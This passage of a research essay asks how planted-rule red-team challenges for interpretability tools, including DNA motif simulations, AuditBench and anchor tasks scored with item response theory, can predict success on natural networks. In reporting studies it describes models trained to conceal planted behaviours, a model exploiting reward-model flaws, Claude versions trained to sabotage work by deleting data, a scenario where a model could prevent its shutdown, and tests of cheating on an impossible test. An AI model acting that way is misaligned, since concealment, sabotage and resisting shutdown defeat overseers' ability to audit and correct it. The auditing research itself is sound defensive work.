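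There may also be no suitable earlier model for comparison, and the tools did poorly on planted models without one. For a scientific network trained from scratch, the only earlier models are the versions its developers saved during training. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero effectively as a student, but subtracting its activations from those of the finished model would mix the concept of interest with everything else AlphaZero learned in between.

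The form of the answer is usually unknown too. In Pando, knowing that the rule was a shallow decision tree helped nearly as much as access to gradients. Researchers studying orbits could test for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them. Vafa et al. and Liu et al. both acknowledge that their methods need a candidate in advance. The work on AlphaZero did not need one, but it produced vectors and example positions that someone still had to interpret.

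A scientific network also learns many facts at once, which makes coincidental matches likely. Suppose an analyst compares 10,000 features with 200 annotations, and an unrelated pair passes the test for a match once in 100,000 comparisons. The 2 million comparisons would produce about 20 false matches, and some of these may be among the most striking matches, which the analyst might then report. With a planted rule, the analyst usually submits one answer or a short list, and the organisers know which answer is right.

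A red team's judge only has to decide whether a report correctly describes the network, but a scientist also needs to know whether it correctly describes the world. For example, a network trained on images of cells might rely on a difference in brightness between two microscopes because one laboratory used the first for healthy cells and the other for diseased ones. An analyst who discovered this would understand how the network classifies cells but would have learned nothing about disease. An experiment on new cells could show that the brightness difference isn't a sign of disease, but further analysis of the network might not.

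### Planting motifs in DNA

Regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls gene activity, has dealt with unknown answers for longer than the auditing literature has. Researchers train networks to predict, for example, whether a stretch of DNA is accessible to proteins in a certain type of cell, and then want to know which parts of the sequence the network relied on. Often these are motifs, short patterns of letters to which transcription factors (proteins that help switch genes on and off) bind.

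The true motifs in real DNA are usually unknown, so researchers commonly test their tools on simulated sequences with known motifs, as *inMOTIFin* (2025) notes. They plant the answer in the data rather than in the network, and the network learns it by ordinary training, as in Casper's challenge.

The simplest method starts with a random sequence. A program draws a motif from a table of how often each letter occurs at each position in the motif, then inserts it at a random point in the sequence. In one widely used version, the network has to recognise sequences of about 1,000 letters that contain the motif for a transcription factor called TAL1. The core of this motif is CAGATG. If all four letters are equally common, a given six-letter string appears by chance in about one in five random sequences of this length, so even with this method, a complete answer key has to include copies that nobody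 planted.

In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) argued that such data are too simple. In real DNA, transcription factors often bind together, and some motifs tend to occur near the centre of a regulatory region. A tool that works when a single motif can appear anywhere may fail when the motif's position and the presence of other motifs matter.

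Their procedure therefore begins with real 400-letter sequences, some accessible in one type of cell and others accessible only in different types. A program searches the first group for common motifs and records their positions in both groups. The researchers then shuffle each accessible sequence in a way that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. This destroys any motifs that the search missed. Finally, they put the motifs that the search found back in their original positions, with their original letters.

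The inaccessible sequences receive their own motifs in the same way, but on backgrounds made by shuffling accessible sequences. Otherwise, a network could tell the two groups apart by how often they contain the letters G and C, which can differ between accessible and inaccessible DNA. Both groups have similar backgrounds and share many motifs, so the network has to learn which arrangements of motifs matter. A last search finds motifs that the shuffling created by accident.

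### What changed when the data became more realistic

Prakash and colleagues made one such data set for each of five cell lines. They fine-tuned two types of network on each data set and compared 19 variants of the interpretation methods by how well each variant ranked letters inside motifs above letters outside them.

A method based on GradCAM, which researchers originally developed for images, had done well on a variation of the simple TAL1 task. On the new data it did poorly. GradCAM assigns one weight to each filter, a small detector that the network applies at every position in the sequence:

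αₖ = (1/L) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢ

Here y is the network's output, Aₖ,ᵢ is the activation of filter k at position i, and L is the number of positions. Suppose a filter responds equally to two copies of a motif, one at the centre and one at the edge, but only the central copy affects the output. If these are the only two positions and their gradients are 1 and 0, GradCAM averages the gradients and gives both copies a weight of 0.5. The averaging did little harm in the simple task because the motif's position did not matter.

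The researchers checked this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, without averaging. In the network with the shorter filters, this method performed far better than GradCAM at the same layer. Averaging was probably more harmful with shorter filters because they cover only eight letters at a time, so their importance depends more on what neighbouring filters detect.

Integrated gradients ranked near the top for finding circuits in ordinary language models, but they also had trouble on these data, sometimes doing worse than multiplying each input by its gradient. The method gradually changes a reference sequence into the real one, so the intermediate inputs contain positions that are, for example, half A and half G. The network was never trained on such mixtures, and its outputs on them were erratic. This weakness comes from applying the method to DNA, so a challenge that used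 only language models would not have revealed it.

The evidence for realism has limits. GradCAM's good result came from another study, which differed in more than its data, although the comparison without averaging supports the explanation. The networks also ranked a random accessible sequence above a random inaccessible one only 77% to 85% of the time, so they had probably not learned to use every planted motif.

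This may have made some correct answers look wrong. The most direct method in the comparison changes one letter at a time and measures the effect on the output. It scored slightly lower than DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on a sequence with those on a reference. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a single change may not disrupt a motif enough to matter. Alternatively, some motifs in the answer key may have no effect in their context, in which case the method correctly ignored them.

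### Deliberate difficulty without an adversary

None of these changes to the DNA was meant to defeat a particular tool. A red team could go further and make the motifs, or any other planted rule, deliberately hard to find. It is debatable whether this would make the exercise a better or worse guide to science.

One argument for obfuscating a planted rule is that it can block shortcuts that don't exist in scientific networks, such as asking the model for its rule. Analysts who rely on these shortcuts get high scores for skills that don't help with a network trained on cell data.

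Deliberate obstacles can also resemble natural ones. In ordinary networks, the inputs to a neuron sometimes cancel each other, so none of them seems important. DeepLIFT includes a rule called RevealCancel to detect this. Gradients can also vanish because the evidence for the network's answer is already so strong that changing one input makes no difference. A red team that plants cancelling units or flat gradients may only be exaggerating these problems, and a tool that can handle the exaggerated versions should also handle the natural ones.

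A third argument is that biologists have already discovered many of the regularities that are easy to see, so whatever else a network has learned is probably harder to find. Easy planted rules might therefore make analysts overconfident.

This last argument seems the weakest. A regularity may have escaped biologists because it involves many variables or because they lacked the data, but that doesn't mean a network stores it in a form that defeats gradient attribution. A red team could imitate this kind of difficulty by using ordinary training to teach a model a more complicated rule.

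The argument from natural obstacles is better, but it depends on how strong those obstacles are. When Prakash and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with and without RevealCancel, the two versions performed similarly, and the choice of reference sequence mattered more. Cancellation therefore seems to have been a minor problem in their networks. Tools would have scored well on a challenge full of cancelling units by handling cancellation, but researchers would have learned nothing from it about how to choose a reference.

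Exaggerated obstacles can also reverse the ranking of tools. Suppose tool A recovers 70% of rules from ordinary networks and tool B recovers 50%. A red team expects analysts to use tool A and flattens the gradients it needs, so A's score falls to 20% while B's falls only to 45%. Scientists who relied on these results would choose B and recover fewer rules from their own networks. A red team that targets the best available tool will tend to lower that tool's score more than the others'.

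The shortcuts are a real problem, but closing them does not always require obfuscation. The genomics researchers prevented their networks from relying on the frequency of G and C by matching the backgrounds, without disguising any motifs. Removing a shortcut this way brings the task closer to the scientist's situation, but adding an obstacle does so only if ordinary networks contain the same obstacle at a similar strength, which the red team should have to show. By this standard, non-disclosure training is defensible for a chat model that would otherwise reveal its rule, and pointless for a network that outputs only numbers. The red team would need evidence that trained networks contain cancelling units before adding them, and the evidence from DeepLIFT suggests using few.

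## Setting difficulty so that scores carry over

A red team can make a planted rule almost as hard to recover as it likes. For its scores to predict success on networks that nobody has tampered with, it has to choose both how much difficulty to add and what kind. No study described so far offers a complete method for doing this, but researchers have tried parts of one. The table sets out a procedure and shows how far the evidence supports each step.

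| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Change one source of difficulty at a time and report every score | Tested for some sources |
| Weight the scores by how common each type of concealment is in practice | Proposal, though published scores allow the arithmetic |
| Give the same analysts planted tasks and anchor tasks | Proposal, using standard statistics from educational testing |
| Check whether a judge can tell planted cases from natural ones | Tested on conversations, not on networks |

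Anchor tasks are recovery tasks on rules that nobody planted, where the organisers know the answer from some other source.

### Changing one thing at a time

Organisers could begin with a plain version of the task. For the approval rule, this version might give analysts who know the topic a fixed number of queries to a model that learned the rule from demonstrations. Each further version would differ from the plain one in one way, such as a rule with more fields, a rarer trigger, false reasons or another planting recipe. The organisers would then publish the scores on every version, with and without each tool.

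An average score can hide differences that a breakdown by behavior shows. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that summaries of conversations by the auditing program Petri lowered the agent's average success rate slightly, from 35.5% with chat alone to 30.9%. But on models that defer to users who are wrong, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 of 64 to 41. On models that withhold information to protect animals, they lowered it from 60 to 37. An auditor who is mainly worried about deference should probably use the summaries despite the lower average.

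Changing one source of difficulty at a time can miss effects that appear only when sources are combined. With five sources and two settings for each, changing one at a time requires only six versions, while testing every combination requires 32. A reasonable compromise is to add to the six versions the few combinations that seem most likely to matter, such as planting method with non-disclosure training.

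Each version also needs many runs. If two tools each succeed about a quarter of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points between them would be only just distinguishable from noise even after 600 runs each. That is nearly three times as many runs as AuditBench has for each tool in each group of models. Testing new rules is more useful than repeating runs on the same rule, because a rule that happens to suit one tool will suit it every time.

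The scoring rule affects difficulty too. A reader who had spoken to Sheshadri and colleagues commented on their post that the high success rate of chat alone was partly due to the agent being allowed ten guesses. Organisers should keep the number of guesses the same across versions or vary it deliberately as another source of difficulty.

### Staged hints

Hints let organisers change what the analysts know without changing the network. In the first round of *Who's the Evil Twin?*, the red team trained pairs of image classifiers. One network in each pair had learned to label any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The analysts had to identify that network, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

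Their best method changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased a network's error, then compared the errors of the two networks. It was right 82% of the time both without a hint and with one of the hints. Another hint let the analysts concentrate on trucks, which raised accuracy to 100%. A method that added random noise to the pictures scored 58% without that hint and 54% with it. Even the best method could not reconstruct the red triangle, so its perfect score was for finding the altered network, not for recovering the rule.

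The later rounds are hard to compare because the model, the rule and the hints all changed together. When the rule was to invent cures for incurable diseases, the red team suggested asking the model for a story about someone with cancer, which nearly gave away the trigger. In another round, analysts extracted a language model's hidden instructions without any hint.

For a scientific challenge, organisers could set the same sequence of hints for every rule before the analysts begin. Analysts might start with no hint, then learn the topic, then which inputs matter, and finally the form of the rule. The score after the topic hint is the most relevant, because a scientist usually knows the topic but not the form.

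### Building a model to test one thing

Some interpretability researchers think planted models are useful only when built to test one specific thing. For example, a model with cancelling units can show whether a tool copes with them, but someone who explores the same model freely, hoping to discover something general, may mostly learn how the red team made it. The researchers who hold this view prefer natural models for open-ended exploration. Others agree about exploration but think method development should rely more on planted models, since the answer is known.

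The differences between planting recipes support the sceptics. If the same rule is easy to read after one kind of training and hard after another, a discovery about one planted model may not hold for the next. Versions that differ in only one respect fit this view well, because each can be used to test a narrow question. But organisers can't use these narrow results to predict what will happen in practice unless they know how often each kind of difficulty occurs there.

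### Weighting the types of concealment

Let gₖ be the number of percentage points that a tool adds to the success rate on concealment of type k, and let wₖ be the share of real cases that resemble this type. The expected gain in practice is

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Challenges measure the gains, but nobody knows the weights.

AuditBench's four groups of models can serve as four types. The table shows the average gain from the five white-box tools over chat alone, in percentage points.

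| How the models learned the rule | Weaker non-disclosure training | Stronger non-disclosure training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | +0.9 (probably) | −3.8 |

For demonstration-trained models with the weaker training, Sheshadri and colleagues report roughly flat success rates of 34.4% and 33.5%, but don't say which is the rate with tools. It is therefore unclear whether the tools slightly helped or hurt. Similar comparisons elsewhere in the paper give the tool's figure first. If this one does too, the tools produced a small gain.

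With equal weights, the expected gain is

(6.7 + 0.9 − 3.5 − 3.8) / 4 ≈ +0.1

or about −0.4 if the uncertain sign is negative. Someone who thinks 70% of real cases resemble the easiest group, and 10% each of the others, should expect a gain of about 4 points. Someone who puts 40% on each group with stronger training and 10% on each of the others should expect a loss of about 2. The same measurements can therefore support using white-box tools or avoiding them, and most of the disagreement would be about which models resemble real ones.

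Real cases may also resemble none of the types. We can add a term w₀g₀ for these, where g₀ is unknown. For a network trained on cell images, w₀ is close to 1, since nobody trained it on documents or trained it not to reveal what it learned. We can then learn almost nothing about G from AuditBench's gains, however precisely the researchers measured them.

A comparison between two tools is safe if the same tool wins under every plausible weighting. This is easy to check because G changes linearly as weight moves from one type to another. If organisers can't rule out any weighting, the same tool has to win on every type. If they can limit each weight to a range, they only need to check the extreme combinations of weights.

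Some of AuditBench's results probably pass this test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering models towards honesty was harmful across the board, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. The most successful tool, scaffolded text completion, is less reliable than its overall rate of 58.0% suggests. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two groups.

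A gain is also specific to the tools that researchers tested. One commenter on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues saw the results as meaningful evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits. Another replied that the results count mainly against the best current methods, and that much better ones may exist. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a newer white-box method, tried on AuditBench, that subtracts the original weights from the planted model's weights and keeps only the single largest pattern in the difference. It works because the changes from planting are concentrated in a few directions.

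Part of this concentration may come from how the models were trained. Instead of retraining the whole model, Sheshadri and colleagues added two small sets of weights, one for the behaviour and one for non-disclosure. Together these can change each of the model's large weight matrices in at most 128 independent directions out of thousands. A network trained from scratch has no such restriction, and no earlier version to subtract, so a high score for this method on AuditBench would be weak evidence of how well it would work on such a network.

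### Putting planted and natural tasks on one scale

Since nobody knows the weights, a more direct approach is to test the same analysts on planted rules and natural ones. Comparing the raw scores is not enough, because a low score could mean weak analysts or hard tasks. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two. In its simplest model, the probability that an analyst recovers a rule is

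P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

where s is the analyst's skill and d is the task's difficulty. An analyst whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If skill exceeds difficulty by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it exceeds it by 2, the probability is 88%. Only the difference matters, so organisers can set the average difficulty of their planted tasks to zero.

They can also model where the difficulty comes from:

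d = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a feature of the task, such as the number of fields in the rule or whether the model gives false reasons. Each a is the difficulty that feature adds, which the organisers estimate from the profile, and c is the difficulty of a task with none of these features.

Suppose three teams attempt both planted and anchor tasks. The percentages below are invented, and the last two columns show two possible results on the anchors.

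| Team | Planted tasks | Anchors, result A | Anchors, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| Green | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| Blue | 88 | 50 | 12 |

The teams' estimated skills, based on the planted tasks, are 0, 1 and 2. In result A, the Blue team has a skill of 2 and succeeds on half of the anchors, so the anchors must have a difficulty of 2. The other teams' scores give the same difficulty. The planted tasks are therefore too easy by 2 units, but they rank the teams correctly. If the teams had done better on the anchors than on the planted tasks, the planted tasks would be too hard.

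In result B, the scores imply difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, so no single difficulty fits. The best team on planted rules is also the worst on natural ones. Making the planted tasks harder or easier would not help, because they reward a different skill. The red team would have to change what makes the tasks difficult, perhaps by replacing a trace of narrow fine-tuning that the blue team has learned to exploit.

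Even in result A, some ways of closing the gap are better than others. Suppose each extra field adds 0.5 to the difficulty and a set of cancelling units adds 2. Adding four fields or one set of cancelling units would lower the average score by the same amount, but the choice could change which tool looks best. To avoid this, the organisers should add whichever feature the anchors also have.

To compare tools in this way, they should treat each combination of analyst and tool as a separate test-taker. Otherwise the model assumes that the same tasks are hard with every tool. Pando's results contradict this, since relevance patching helped more at some depths than at others.

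A small number of anchors gives only a rough estimate. With 12 anchors of equal difficulty and the success rates in result A, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is about 0.4, even if the organisers know the teams' skills exactly. The 95% range is about 1.2 to 2.8, which is narrow enough to show that the planted tasks are too easy but too wide to show by how much.

### Finding anchors

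Biology has several candidates, including annotated protein features and DNA motifs confirmed in the laboratory. The organisers have to check that the network uses the regularity, because a network can predict well without it, as the orbit network did without Newton's law.

Analysts may also know the answer already. Someone studying a protein network might report that it detects zinc binding only because textbooks mention it. As a control, organisers could train a second network on data with that regularity removed. An analyst who reports it for both networks is probably relying on prior knowledge. Training the second network would take a lot of compute if the network is large, but would be feasible for a small one.

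A harder problem is that only regularities people have already discovered can serve as anchors. Undiscovered ones may be harder to recognise, even if the network stores them in the same way. So anchors can correct for the difference between planted and natural rules, but not between known and unknown ones.

Real audits could supply anchors for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried the same tool on a planted model and in an audit of a model that Anthropic was about to release. The tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

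‖h − R(z)‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The planted model was Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. The researchers trained the tool on ordinary text that did not include the documents about the fictional Oxford study. AI agents with the tool could still discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. But when agents could search the collection that contained the fictional documents, searching alone worked well and the tool added nothing.

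The choice of layer made the planted task easier than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Analysts studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

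In the real audit, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This case could serve as an anchor, because nobody planted the fault and the training data independently supported the answer. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger check.

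The two cases show that a tool can be useful on both kinds of model, but they don't show that success on one kind predicts success on the other. The audit supplied a few case studies and gave no count of failures, so there is no success rate to compare with the agents' results. The tool also often invents details. Its claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than its specific claims, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions. A correct theme was enough to help the auditors, but a scientist would need the details. The tool also currently requires a network that can generate text.

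### Telling planted cases from natural ones

Organisers can check realism by asking whether a judge can tell a planted network from a natural one. This is still a proposal for networks, but *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applies a similar test to conversations produced by Petri. Petri tests a model by acting out situations, and the model might behave differently if it recognises the test. The researchers showed a language model judge one of Petri's conversations next to a real one and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks Petri's conversation as the real one, so 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

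Petri normally invents the instructions, tools and program code in its scenarios. When Kissane and colleagues gave it real ones, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, averaged over 50 conversations. In each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program without changing its test, which was impossible to pass. The model did not cheat significantly more or less often. So a large gain in realism may not change the result that organisers care about, at least while the judge can still often spot the test.

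The win rate also depends heavily on the comparison. When the judge compared real conversations with each other, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as tests. A low rate can therefore reflect an unusual subject rather than an artificial case. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real tools and code left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and code to the rewrite raised it to only 19.3%.

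To compare with the planted networks, the organisers would need natural networks of the same size, trained on similar data. The judge could see the weights, or the output of a tool on both networks. Having the judge compare natural networks with each other would show how often it singles one out for irrelevant reasons. The judge should also explain its choices, because some differences matter more than others. If it recognises planted models by a shift in their activations, a tool that reads this shift will score too well. If it recognises them by slightly worse grammar, the scores may be fine.

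### When failure on an easy test carries over

Making the test deliberately easy can avoid most of this work if every feature that adds difficulty is at least as strong in the real case as in the test. Under the difficulty formula, a tool that fails such a test will also fail in practice. If even one feature is stronger in the test, the test may be harder overall than the real case.

In a test that was meant to be basic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade audits. A human auditor received about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for two harmless ones, and identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditing agent that had produced the conversations flagged only one of the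 three saboteurs in its own reports and average scores.

The agent failed because the test had more background misbehaviour than a real audit would, so the result is less discouraging for real audits than it looks. The harmless models in the test misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. The agent had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations that contained other kinds of misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released model. The test was still easier than a real audit in one respect, because it involved no concealment, which a real saboteur might attempt.

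The human auditor coped with the same noise by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A feature can therefore make a test hard for one method but have little effect on another, so organisers have to check the argument separately for each method.

Zhong and colleagues claim that a method that does poorly on Pando is unlikely to work in a real audit. Pando's short rules and labelled fields do make it easier than a real audit, but the claim is complicated by the damage that fine-tuning did to the models, which may have made them harder to interpret with the logit lens.

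Success on a hard test carries over to practice only under the opposite condition, that the test is no easier than practice in any respect. A tool might recover a rule from a model with strong non-disclosure training only because narrow fine-tuning left a readable trace. In a network trained on cell images, the lack of such a trace could make a rule harder to recover overall, even though the network was never trained to conceal it.
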